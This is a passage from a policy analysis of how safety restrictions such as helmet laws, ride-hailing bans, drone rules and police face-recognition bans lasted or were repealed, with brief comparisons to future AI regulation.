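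The effect of the second round of federal pressure is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* says that both rounds of incentives led states to adopt universal laws. But Preusser and colleagues found that the 1991 act had little effect, since Maryland was the only state to pass a universal law after 1991 and most of the other new laws came before the act. The design may explain the difference between the two rounds. The original penalty took money away from a state, while the 1991 version moved some of it from road building to the state's own safety programs.

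The changes led to more deaths, though estimates of how many vary. In 1991, Congress's General Accounting Office reviewed 20 studies and found that death rates were mostly 20 to 40 percent lower under universal helmet laws. By that estimate, repealing such a law should raise the death rate by 25 to 67 percent. But David Houston and Lilliard Richardson compared all the states from 1975 to 2004 and found an average increase of only 12.2 percent after repeal, according to Medical Xpress (2008).

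Death counts from a single state are a poor guide to the effect of helmet laws. Deaths of motorcycle operators in Arkansas rose by 21 percent between 1996 and 1998, after the state weakened its law, but the increase was only from 19 to 23 and could easily be chance. The 31 percent rise in Texas, from 101 to 132, is more convincing, since the national total rose by only 7 percent. IIHS's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* (2024) estimates that universal helmet laws in every state would have saved 22,058 lives between 1976 and 2022, or 11 percent of all riders killed.

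These deaths did little to bring the laws back. A rider who goes without a helmet and survives notices no harm, and the public rarely connects a particular death with a legislative vote years earlier.

### Why belt laws lasted and helmet laws did not

Seat-belt and motorcycle-helmet laws both make people wear something uncomfortable for their own protection, and both provoked arguments about freedom. One might expect belt laws to be weaker, because they annoy many more people.

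Habit partly explains why seat-belt laws have lasted. Belt use among drivers rose from 11 percent in 1980 to 49 percent in 1990, and among adults in front seats it reached 91.3 percent in 2025, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Someone who buckles up without thinking hardly notices the law and gains nothing from its repeal. Belt laws also helped create this habit, an example of policy feedback. The habit was still weak when Nebraska repealed its law. Belt use there fell from 40 percent in 1986 to 32 percent by 1992, still above the 23 percent of 1984, according to figures cited in the Nebraska Legislature.

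Obeying a law does not by itself make the behavior a habit. Before Texas and Arkansas weakened their helmet laws in 1997, 97 percent of riders in both states wore helmets, a higher rate than seat-belt use has ever reached nationally. By May 1998, helmet use had fallen to 66 percent in Texas and 52 percent in Arkansas. Many riders had obeyed the law for years without accepting it, and still found it a burden. AI companies may likewise comply with a rule they still want to get rid of.

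Helmet laws also met stronger resistance because they affected fewer people. The United States had about 3.9 million registered motorcycles in 1998, so riders were a small minority. In Wilson's terms, a helmet law concentrates its costs on riders, while other people gain only a little, for instance through lower medical costs. Riders had clubs, magazines and a national association, and some cared enormously about the issue. The libertarian magazine Reason describes Richard Quigley, a Californian who spent seven years fighting the state's helmet law on the streets and in court. Motorists had no comparable organization after the campaigns of the 1980s. Bikers had also helped lead the fight against the Massachusetts seat-belt law.

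Finally, belt laws had wealthier backers than helmet laws. Carmakers funded a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, and by the time it closed in 1992, state belt laws covered 93 percent of the population. The carmakers' original motive had already disappeared, because the states missed Dole's deadline and airbags became compulsory anyway. Belt laws remained after the group closed, and many states later made them stricter by letting police stop drivers for not wearing a belt. Helmet laws depended much more on federal money, and the number of states with a universal law fell by 28 between 1975 and 1980.

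We can't tell how much each difference contributed, because all of them would have affected the outcome in the same direction. But the helmet laws suggest that a restriction isn't safe just because it has survived its first few years. Many had lasted most of a decade when Congress removed the penalty, and then fell within two or three years.

### Repeals that did not last

Louisiana required all riders to wear helmets in 1968, narrowed the law to minors in 1976, restored it in 1982, weakened it again in 1999 and restored it again in 2004, according to NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Reinstatement of the Motorcycle Helmet Law in Louisiana* (2008). The universal law is still in force. Few states have changed their helmet laws so often, but Texas and Nebraska also restored universal laws and later weakened them again.

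Rules were easiest to restore where a legislature could pass them again by an ordinary vote. The regulator could not bring back the seat-belt interlock because Congress had taken away its power to require it. A state would face a similar obstacle if federal law pre-empted its AI rule, because it would have to persuade Congress before it could restore the rule.

As with New York's school bans, the outcome depends on when one checks. Massachusetts passed its first seat-belt law in 1985. Two and five years later, the state had no such law, and an observer would probably have concluded that voters had settled the question. By 1995, it had a belt law again, with a higher fine, and voters had approved it.

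## Bans on ride-hailing

Ride-hailing is the historical case that best fits the view that restrictions erode once people like a technology. Companies such as Uber and Lyft let passengers book a car and driver through an app, and passengers noticed the benefit on every trip. When officials banned or capped the service, users knew what they would lose and who was responsible.

Many of the best-known bans ended, but not necessarily because of users. The bans also had stronger defenders than most AI rules have, because taxi owners and drivers were losing money to the new services. Officials cited safety and traffic, but many were also protecting the taxi industry, so these rules were only partly precautionary.

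### Protests in Indonesia and London

Indonesia's ban lasted about a day. On December 17, 2015, the transport ministry announced a ban on motorcycle taxis, known as *ojek*, and the apps used to book them. Under a 2009 law, a public transport vehicle needs at least three wheels. Consumers protested on social media, and President Joko Widodo wrote on Twitter that "our people need ojek". The ministry lifted the ban the next day, according to Digital News Asia's *Indonesia lifts ride-sharing ban in quick 'u-turn'* (2015).

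The minister's stated reason was that the government couldn't provide enough reliable public transport, so motorcycle taxis could operate until it did. Indonesia's consumer organization said the ban had come too late because the service had become part of society, as the erosion view predicts. But motorcycle taxis were much older than the apps, and many people made a living from them. GoJek, the largest app, had more than 200,000 drivers. The president could also overrule the minister, so it's hard to know whether users would have succeeded without the president's support.

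A much larger protest in London had less effect. In September 2017 the city's transport regulator, Transport for London (TfL), refused to renew Uber's license. It objected to how the company reported serious crimes and arranged background checks on drivers, and to software that could hide the app's real activity from officials. Uber started a petition that drew more than 850,000 signatures, but TfL didn't change its decision. Users never lost the service, because Uber could legally keep operating while it appealed.

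In June 2018 a magistrate gave Uber a 15-month license. By then the company accepted that TfL had been right to refuse it a license, but argued that it had since reformed. TfL refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had put their photos on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Another magistrate granted an 18-month license in September 2020. Both magistrates had to decide whether Uber was a "fit and proper" operator, and the company's popularity doesn't count in that test. TfL didn't keep Uber out, but it got many of the changes it wanted.

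### American cities and the states above them

The city council in Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to undergo fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to replace the ordinance with lighter rules, but in May 2016 voters, including users of the apps, rejected it by 56 to 44 percent. Both companies left within days. Smaller apps kept operating under the city's rules, so residents still had ride-hailing. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that overrode Austin's rules and didn't require fingerprinting, and Uber and Lyft returned. There was no second local vote to show whether residents had changed their minds.

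In *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) studied 174 American cities that Uber entered between 2011 and 2015 and found that 62 of them (36 percent) banned the service soon after it arrived. They identified the bans from 8,183 news articles. The bans included cases where a city fined or arrested drivers, or set new rules so demanding that a company left.

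The researchers then compared the cities statistically, allowing for differences such as the taxi industry's revenue, the crime rate and how early Uber had arrived. Bans were more likely where the mayor had won more elections. For an average city, the chance of a ban was about four percentage points higher with each additional term. Paik and colleagues suggest that a mayor with little fear of losing can side with local taxi companies against a much larger number of passengers.

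A mayor's tenure made less difference in large cities and in cities with high unemployment, where more people might welcome the work. With a four-term mayor, the predicted chance of a ban was 46 percent in a smaller city and 11 percent in a larger one. The chance was 45 percent where unemployment was low and 18 percent where unemployment was high. In the raw data, however, bans were more common in larger cities.

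These results give the erosion view some support, since mayors who had to worry about the next election seem to have paid more attention to passengers. However, the number of terms measures that worry only indirectly, and long-serving mayors may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. Bans were also slightly rarer where Uber was much cheaper than a taxi, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.187). If the size of the benefit to users had been decisive, the difference would probably have been clearer.

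Paik and colleagues studied how cities first responded, not how the bans ended. Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, counted 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019, and found that companies seeking legal status nearly always bypassed the cities and turned to the states. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. It also sent users in-app messages linking to petitions addressed to their legislators.

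Wen and colleagues tracked lobbying and the mobilization of users in every state from 2012 to 2019. A state where Uber had mobilized its users was more than four times as likely to legalize ride-hailing in a given year as a similar state where it hadn't. But states where Uber had mobilized users also required about 75 percent more of the four protections the researchers counted: extra insurance, fingerprinting, commercial licenses and vehicle inspections. Heavier lobbying was associated with fewer protections.

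One likely reason is that users didn't simply repeat the company's message. The link with stricter rules appeared only where people could edit the text sent to their legislators, so some may have asked for protections that Uber opposed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 76 percent of riders considered insurance, driver registration and identification plates essential to public safety. Like the robotaxi passengers who still wanted oversight, these riders wanted rules for a service they used. But the survey didn't include non-riders, so it can't show whether using the service changed anyone's views.

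The study doesn't establish cause and effect either. Uber may have called on its users mainly in states where it was already in trouble and that were likely to adopt strict rules anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this by using Airbnb hosts' protests to predict where Uber would mobilize people, but they make no causal claim. Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its number of lobbyists kept growing. The company may have noticed the petitions' side effects, or needed petitions less as more states legalized the service.

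### New York drops a cap and later passes one

New York City twice considered limiting the number of ride-hailing cars, under the same mayor and with the same company dominating the market. The limit failed in 2015 and passed in 2018, when many more people were using ride-hailing.

In July 2015 the New York City Council was about to vote on a bill that would have held the growth of ride-hailing fleets to 1 percent during a yearlong study. Uber added a "De Blasio" feature to its app, named after Mayor Bill de Blasio, which showed no cars available. It also ran television ads saying the bill would destroy 10,000 jobs, according to Engadget's *New York City halts its plan to slow down Uber* (2015). Celebrities and Governor Andrew Cuomo also opposed the cap. Thousands of users signed petitions and emailed council members at Uber's request, and Paik and colleagues say this arguably tipped the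 outcome.

Just before the vote, the city agreed to a four-month study with no cap in the meantime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015). Uber, in turn, would hand over an unprecedented amount of ride data, make its cars more accessible and contribute money to public transit, Insurance Journal (2015) reported. The $2 million study did not revive the cap. It found that the apps were not adding to congestion, according to Mays (2016), in *City Study Thwarts Pols' Accusation That Uber Causes Traffic Congestion*.

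In August 2018 the council voted to stop issuing new licenses for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The Express Tribune reported that the number of ride-hailing vehicles had grown from about 12,600 in 2015 to about 80,000. Automotive Fleet gave higher figures, 63,000 and more than 100,000, perhaps because it included older car services. On either count, the companies presumably had far more passengers to mobilize than in 2015.

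But the harm had also become easier to see. Taxi medallions, the tradable permits to operate yellow cabs, had lost most of their value, and many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy one. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018 (Khalifeh 2026, *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*). Supporters of the cap, who in 2015 had mostly warned about the future, could now point to deaths and crowded streets, whatever the earlier traffic study had found. A year of scandals about its conduct had also made Uber a less sympathetic opponent.

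The coalition for the cap was also broader in 2018. Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, analyzed the public debate over Uber in New York and concluded that the outcome of regulation depended on who could assemble a broad coalition, and that the stories people told about the issue affected who joined. In 2018 the council combined the cap with minimum pay for app drivers, which gave some of Uber's drivers a reason to support the package. In 2015 the company had been able to present the cap as a threat to their jobs.

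Riders also had less to gain from further growth in 2018 than in 2015. Neither cap would have removed any cars from the road, although Uber's empty map in 2015 made it look as if that year's cap would. But the 2015 cap would have stopped a young service from expanding. If the fleet grew by the same percentage each year between 2015 and 2018, the 2015 cap would have prevented the addition of about 10,000 cars in its first year, by either newspaper's count. By 2018, most people who wanted a ride could already get one quickly.

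The cap is still in force. In 2019 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission made it permanent, Auto Rental News reported. The most serious attempt to weaken it came in 2023, when the commission exempted electric cars and received about 7,000 applications, according to Newsday's *NYC sees flood of electric vehicle for-hire license requests*. The Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the commission from processing most of the applications. The alliance's director told Streetsblog NYC (2023) that drivers wouldn't let the commission "undo the years of progress" they had made since winning the cap. The cap helps people who already have a license, and they defend it, an effect known as policy feedback.

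By February 2026, the city was again offering new licenses almost only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). The city had 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles, 14 percent fewer than in August 2019. Yet Uber and Lyft trips rose by 4.9 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, partly because drivers can make more trips with the same car. The average wait in January 2026 was 5.4 minutes, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes since 2018, so passengers have little reason to wonder whether waits would be shorter without the cap.

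### China: users in Beijing, taxi drivers everywhere else

China's experience suggests that users can matter even without elections, but that an organized industry can matter more. *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao, 2025) draws on four years of fieldwork and 339 interviews with drivers, officials and managers in 21 cities. Didi is the Chinese counterpart of Uber.

In 2015 China's Ministry of Transportation published draft national rules that would have treated ride-hailing much like traditional taxis. Middle-class consumers, academics and journalists objected, and some commentators compared the draft to the 1865 British law that limited motor vehicles to walking pace. The National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning agency, also opposed the ministry's approach. The final rules, issued in July 2016, dropped many of the restrictions but left the details to local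 governments.

Local officials had more to fear from taxi drivers. In Qingdao, the price of a taxi license fell by half between 2013 and mid-2015. Drivers went on strike and demonstrated around the time of an international summit there, and the city then imposed severe limits on ride-hailing. A Shenzhen official told the researchers that if the city relaxed its rules, taxi drivers would make trouble and local government would "take the hit". The China Labour Bulletin recorded 1,204 collective actions related to taxis and ride-hailing between 2014 and 2024.

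Xiong and Qiao analyzed the rules of 252 cities and found that all but two restricted the type of car drivers could use, often requiring one more expensive than a taxi. Beijing and Shanghai also required drivers to have local household registration, which is very hard for migrants to get. National officials reviewed whether such requirements were legal, but many cities kept them.

A few cities paid taxi drivers instead of restricting their competitors. Taiyuan gave drivers up to 220,000 yuan toward a 300,000-yuan electric taxi from BYD, a carmaker that had agreed to invest in the city. The drivers became less opposed to Didi. Compensation like this can lead a restriction's supporters to stop defending it, even if users do nothing.

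### Courts that lifted bans

Courts ended two bans, and users had no formal say in either case. One was in Turkey, where an Istanbul court blocked Uber's app in October 2019 after taxi operators brought a case over unfair competition. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had declared the year before that Uber was finished, so the company could expect no help from the government. A higher court still lifted the block in December 2020.

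In April 2025, a judge in the Indian state of Karnataka halted motorcycle taxis until the state made rules for them. Drivers spent months asking legislators for relief, but the ban ended because ride-hailing companies appealed. In January 2026 the state's High Court ruled that motorcycles could qualify as transport vehicles and that a total ban was an unreasonable restraint on trade, as Abrar reports in *Bike taxis set to make a comeback in Karnataka as High Court lifts ban*. The judges noted that the state had offered no policy to justify the ban. Operators still need permits.

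### Where restrictions lasted

British Columbia kept ride-hailing out for seven years. Uber closed its first service in Vancouver in 2012, after the province's transport board required it to charge at least 75 Canadian dollars a trip. Before the 2017 provincial election, all three main parties promised to allow ride-hailing. The legislature passed a law in 2018, and Uber and Lyft began operating in January 2020. Voters probably helped end the restriction, but slowly. Few residents had ever used ride-hailing in the province, so the restriction took it away from hardly anyone.

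South Korea's legislature banned a service that people were already using. Tada sent vans with drivers to passengers who booked through an app, and it had about 1.7 million users by early 2020. In February a court acquitted its executives of running an illegal taxi business. The following month, under pressure from taxi drivers, the National Assembly changed the law that Tada had relied on, and the van service closed in April. The Constitutional Court upheld the change in 2021.

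Elsewhere, companies returned by accepting rules they had fought. In Turkey, Uber came back as a way to book licensed taxis. It left Denmark in 2017 because of strict new regulations and returned in 2025 by working with a licensed taxi company. Thelen's *Regulating Uber* compares the United States, Germany and Sweden and finds that they responded to Uber very differently. In Germany, courts banned Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, but passengers can use the app to book licensed ones. Most passengers probably care much more about getting a car quickly at a price they know in advance than about what kind of license the driver has. A rule about drivers can therefore survive after officials let the app return.

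Jamaica announced a ban in 2024 after the death of a teacher who had used a ride-hailing service. It affected passengers even less because many ignored it. The Jamaica Observer reported in December 2025 that the country's competition regulator had concluded that demand remained strong and operators had kept working outside the formal system, and had recommended regulation instead of a ban. People have little reason to campaign against a ban they can easily evade, so weak enforcement can help a restriction remain formally in force.

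### Who ended the restrictions

| Place | Who made the decision | What users did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | The transport ministry, after the president objected | Protested online | Permission until public transport improves |
| London, 2018 and 2020 | Magistrates, on Uber's appeals | Signed Uber's petition | Short licenses and closer oversight |
| Austin, 2017 | The state legislature, after company lobbying | Had been on the losing side of a local vote | State background checks without fingerprinting |
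| Turkey, 2020 | A higher court, on Uber's appeal | Little that affected the ruling | Licensed taxis only |
| British Columbia, 2018–2020 | The provincial legislature and regulator | Supported parties that promised change | Commercial licenses for drivers |
| Karnataka, 2026 | The High Court, on companies' appeals | Little that affected the ruling | Permits for operators |

Users acting alone ended none of these six restrictions. They mattered most in Indonesia, where the president supported them, and probably in British Columbia, where every main party wanted their votes. Companies drove the other four reversals, three through courts and one through a state legislature that overrode a city. These cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, so they can't show how often restrictions are repealed. But the 130 local bans in the United States also suggest that companies played a larger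 role than users, since companies mostly sought to override the bans through state law.

The table leaves out New York's 2015 cap and China's draft rules because neither had come into force. Both are among the clearest examples of users' influence, and Indonesia's ministry gave way within a day of announcing its ban. Officials can easily drop a proposal or a day-old ban, but removing an established law usually takes a court case or a new vote, and companies are much better equipped than their customers to win either. Widespread anger among users is therefore a stronger sign that officials will abandon a proposed AI restriction than that they will repeal one that has been in force for years.

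## Drone rules

Drone rules mostly limit hobbyists and businesses to protect everyone below, whereas ride-hailing bans withheld a service that much of a city wanted. Many people hear drones fly over, but few own one. The United States loosened its rules on flying even though ownership was low, which suggests that restrictions can loosen without most people feeling the benefit. Limits on Chinese-made drones have tightened since, although thousands of users objected.

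### From a prohibition to a written test

In February 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls US airspace, announced that nobody could fly a drone for business without its approval, which it almost never gave to private companies. People who flew for fun had only voluntary guidelines from 1981, so a hobbyist could film a house from the air but could not sell the film to a real estate agent. The FAA feared collisions with aircraft and injuries on the ground, but small drones had not flown enough to show how common either would be.

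The prohibition's legal basis was uncertain. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out a $10,000 fine against Raphael Pirker, who had been paid to film a university campus with a drone, because the FAA had never issued a formal rule. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that decision in November.

By then the FAA had started to make exceptions. In 2012 Congress first told it to integrate drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, and the same law let it grant approvals before a general rule was ready. The drone industry's trade association had lobbied for the law. In September 2014 the FAA exempted six film and television companies. Hollywood's main trade association had helped organize their petitions. Thousands of other businesses then applied, and each had to use a pilot licensed to fly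 crewed aircraft.

The general rule, Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016, and replaced the petition with a written test for a drone pilot's certificate. Drones had to weigh less than 55 pounds, stay within the pilot's sight and generally below 400 feet, and avoid flying at night or over bystanders. Because drone flights were still restricted, the change counts as a weakening rather than a repeal.

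| Date | What a business needed | Authorized use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | An individual exemption | 6 companies |
| August 2015 | An individual exemption | Just over 1,000 exemptions |
| August 2016 | A pilot who had passed the test | More than 5,000 exemptions, granted under the old system |
| End of 2018 | A pilot who had passed the test | About 116,000 certified pilots |
| September 2026 | A pilot who had passed the test | Close to 500,000 certified pilots |

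The earlier counts are the FAA's, and the latest comes from DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026). They don't measure quite the same thing, because a company with one exemption could employ several pilots. But most authorized commercial use clearly came after the rules loosened. Hobby use came before. When the FAA began registering hobbyists in December 2015, nearly 300,000 signed up within a month. Some surely also took paid work illegally, but nobody knows how many.

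This sequence only partly fits the view that restrictions erode as people benefit. Cheap hobby drones must have helped show what the technology could do, but the clearly documented pressure came from companies that expected to make money once the law allowed it, and they didn't need a large group of satisfied customers to push for change.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA has since repeated the process for more ambitious flights. A rule that took effect in 2021 made night flights and some flights over people routine. Pilots still generally need individual permission to fly a drone out of sight, yet Walmart and Amazon already deliver by drone in some areas (Timm, 2026, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*).

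A proposed rule called Part 108 would replace most of these individual approvals with a standard system. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects that the rule could make long-distance flights routine in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety design right. Congress gave the agency until September 2024 to propose the rule. The FAA proposed it on August 7, 2025, almost 11 months late, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final version went to the White House for review on July 10, 2026, and was still there on December 3, four days before the legal deadline.

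The main objections concern safety. Under the proposal, the pilot of a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026, and Ryan reports that Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions. People who fly small private planes would bear much of the burden, while delivery and inspection companies would be the first to gain. In Wilson's terms, this is interest-group politics, with households that want faster deliveries at most a secondary influence.

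### Registration for hobbyists

The FAA's registration rule placed little burden on hobbyists, who had to pay $5, give their name and address, and put a number on their drones. But the 2012 law had also prohibited the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft. John Taylor, a hobbyist who represented himself, sued on that basis, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists on May 19, 2017.

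Congress restored the registration requirement less than seven months after the ruling, in a defense bill that President Trump signed on December 12. The ruling had disappointed the industry's trade association, and the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, had also defended registration. A manufacturer loses few sales over a $5 registration, and it benefits if the public believes officials can trace a reckless pilot. In January 2018 the FAA announced that it had registered a million drones and owners, including 878,000 hobbyists.

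The registration rule therefore lasted longer than the ban on commercial flying, which had powerful opponents and few organized defenders. Congress and the FAA later built stricter rules on it. In October 2018 Congress repealed the protection for model aircraft that Taylor had relied on and told the FAA to create a safety test for hobbyists. The agency later required most drones to broadcast their identity and location, and an appeals court upheld that rule in 2022.

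In ride-hailing, companies rather than users won the court cases, but Taylor, a single drone user, ended a national restriction without a public campaign. He won because the FAA had exceeded its powers, and Congress could grant it the missing power with a short amendment.

### Sweden's nine-month permit rule

Sweden's parliament removed a restriction on camera drones that a court had imposed. On October 21, 2016, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a camera on a drone was a surveillance camera under existing law, even if the pilot did not intend to watch anyone. Pilots then needed a permit from the county authorities, who had to weigh the purpose of the filming against people's privacy, so someone who wanted to photograph a lake was unlikely to get one.

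The most visible pressure for change came from business. UAS Sweden, the drone industry's association, warned that the ruling threatened jobs, and companies that filmed from the air faced losing their work. Hobbyists would also benefit from a change. The government proposed an exemption and parliament approved it. From August 1, 2017, private individuals and companies could again fly camera drones without a surveillance permit, but the exemption did not cover public authorities.

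This restriction was one of the quickest to be removed in any of the historical cases, and it had taken away something people were already using. But no legislature had voted for a permit system for drones, so politicians could undo it without admitting a mistake. Sweden was also moving away from camera surveillance permits in general. A new law in 2018 dropped the requirement for most private camera surveillance, so drone owners would probably have waited only another year if nobody had campaigned for them.

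### Chinese-made drones

American limits on Chinese drones are the best test of whether users can undo a restriction that officials justify on national security grounds. Some have grounded drones that people relied on. In April 2023, Florida stopped public agencies, including police departments, from flying Chinese-made drones they already owned. Police officials objected that the approved alternatives cost more and were less capable. Legislators kept the ban but set aside $25 million for replacements, which gave the agencies less reason to fight it.

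The broadest limits come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize almost any device that emits radio signals before it can be sold. In December 2024, Congress gave security agencies a year to review DJI and its Chinese rival Autel. If they didn't, both companies would go on the FCC's list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. On December 22, 2025, the commission went further and listed every drone made abroad, along with critical components (FCC, 2026). According to the FCC, the security agencies cited possible attacks, surveillance and data theft. They also said that dependence on foreign drones was weakening American manufacturers, so the restriction is partly precautionary and partly industrial policy.

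Under the December listing, owners could keep flying their drones, and shops could keep selling models that the FCC had already authorized. The listing kept out only new models, so loss aversion would have given users little reason to oppose it.

The commission then made several exemptions:

- *January 2026:* drones that the Pentagon had cleared for its own use, and drones with at least 65 percent of their components, by value, made in the United States.
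- *March:* four individual products, according to AVweb's *FCC Exempts Four Drones From Import Ban*.
- *June:* toy drones.
- *July:* another year for January's exemptions, to January 1, 2028, and no end date for foreign products approved individually.

All of the exemptions followed decisions by the Pentagon, and they mostly benefit manufacturers. A company that wants approval for a product has to commit to moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Drones from DJI and Autel would stay on the list even if the companies built them in America, according to an earlier Wiley alert, *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign Produced*. The toy exemption helps some casual users, but no exemption covers the DJI equipment that police, farmers and rescue teams use.

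Instead, the FCC has proposed more restrictions. On July 17, 2026, it proposed to stop imports and sales of already authorized products from nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Four days later it proposed the same for foreign drones it calls "military-grade". An FCC fact sheet (2026) lists seven categories, including drones with thermal cameras, drones with laser sensors for mapping, crop sprayers and docking stations. As DroneXL (2026) pointed out, fire departments, search teams, surveyors and farmers use this equipment every day. Purchases for the federal government would be exempt, but not those by a county sheriff.

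The training company Pilot Institute analyzed all 3,824 readable comments on the FCC's proposed drone ban and found that 98.6 percent opposed it as written, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. Even Skydio, an American manufacturer that stood to gain from the ban, would not fully endorse it. The percentage is weak evidence of what drone pilots in general thought, because people who were content or indifferent had no reason to write, and DJI had urged its customers to comment. DroneXL, a partner of an advocacy group that DJI sponsors, complained that far too few pilots had responded. Even if every comment had come from a different certified pilot, fewer than 1 percent of certified pilots would have taken part. Uber's petition in London drew more than 200 times as many signatures as there were comments on the drone ban.

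Timm, a professional drone pilot, criticized the proposal on December 1, 2026, while it was still pending. It had already taken more than four months, whereas the FCC had finished a similar measure against older listed equipment in three, from March to June. The objections may have slowed the proposal, but it could equally be taking longer because it affects many more American businesses.

DJI has had slightly more success in court than its customers have had with the FCC. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider whether the company belongs on a separate Pentagon list of firms that allegedly support China's military (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). That list limits what the Defense Department can buy, so removal from it would not by itself let DJI sell new models in the United States.

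By December 2026 users had won no exemption for the Chinese drones they relied on. This is partly because some of the national security evidence is secret, so a farmer can show what a sprayer is worth but can't dispute the threat. The restriction has also gained defenders among investors. The FCC says more than $4 billion has gone to US drone producers and related companies since December 2025. Even if the FCC is exaggerating its success, those investors would lose money if DJI returned.

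The pressure from users could still grow. DroneXL expects that an import ban would leave operators unable to repair or replace their equipment over two or three years. The FCC has promised that owners can keep flying their drones, but that promise will help them less as the drones wear out, so 2028 will be a better test of users' influence than 2026.

### Owners and neighbors

Most Americans have never felt much benefit from drones. In 2017 Pew Research Center found that 8 percent of adults owned one, while 59 percent had seen one in flight. People may gain from a cheaper roof inspection or a quicker search for a missing hiker, but they seldom know a drone was involved.

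The public was not asking for looser rules either when the FAA was drafting them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from January 2015, 73 percent of Americans wanted regulations for drones, and 42 percent opposed private ownership altogether. Pew's 2017 survey found that 54 percent thought people should not be allowed to fly drones near homes. Owners were such a small group that the share of non-owners who held this view must have been between 50 percent, if every owner shared it, and 59 percent, if no owner did. So the rules loosened for the sake of a minority while at least half of everyone else wanted drones kept away from homes.

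Neighbors' objections became more concrete once deliveries began. In 2024 the mayor of College Station, Texas, wrote to the FAA about residents' noise complaints after Amazon asked to more than double its daily drone flights there.

But cities can't always give residents the stricter rules they want. Newton, Massachusetts, prohibited flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. Since federal rules generally keep drones under 400 feet, this left pilots almost nowhere to fly. Michael Singer, a Newton doctor with an FAA drone certificate, sued. In September 2017, after the ban had lasted about nine months, a federal judge struck it down because it conflicted with federal law. Pre-emption let one drone owner defeat a rule passed by the elected city council, regardless of how many of his neighbors owned or liked drones.

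## Limits on police surveillance technology

Drone owners know what a drone rule stops them from doing, but when a city bans its police from using face recognition, software that compares a stranger's photo with a database of known faces, most residents lose nothing they have ever used. If the software benefits them, it does so by helping police solve or prevent crimes, and residents usually have to rely on the police to tell them whether it did.

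San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed the first bans on facial recognition in 2019, according to the ABA Journal. A legislative aide in San Francisco said the city was worried that officials could misuse the technology, so the rule was precautionary. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and no new ones in 2022 or 2023. In 2022, about 20 cities and five states still had some kind of ban, according to CPO Magazine. The two outlets may have used different definitions, but their figures suggest that most city bans survived at least their first year or two. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

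### New Orleans bans face recognition and then allows it

For years, New Orleans officials denied that the city's police used face recognition. In November 2020 a police spokesperson admitted to The Lens, a local news site, that officers had access to it through state and federal agencies. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known.

The city council banned facial recognition the next month, along with predictive policing software, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing, and devices that imitate cell towers to intercept phone data. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* and WWNO's *City Council Bans Police From Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) both give the vote as 6–1, with only Jared Brossett opposed. To get that majority, supporters had dropped a proposed ban on license plate readers and a proposed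 system for approving every surveillance tool the city used. The ban still let police use a facial recognition match if no city official had asked for it or known about it beforehand.

Murders in New Orleans rose after recently falling to their lowest level in decades. Homicide reports in the two years to May 2022 were 67 percent higher than in the previous two years, according to *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022). The city had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, far more per resident than any other American city. Ferguson asked the council to repeal the ban, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic and business groups joined the campaign.

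On July 21, 2022, the New Orleans City Council voted 4–2 to let police use face recognition again. The Lens later reported the vote as 5–2, but Myers's *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* lists four supporters and two opponents. The seventh member was at home with COVID.

Under the new rule, the police still could not run face recognition themselves. They could ask state analysts to do it, but only for 39 listed violent crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops*. Department policy also required investigators to try every other way of identifying the person first and to get a supervisor's approval. The council lifted the ban on cell-tower devices but kept the bans on predictive policing and on tracking people by their traits. The sponsor, Eugene Green, had tried to lift all four bans in February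 but had to narrow the proposal.

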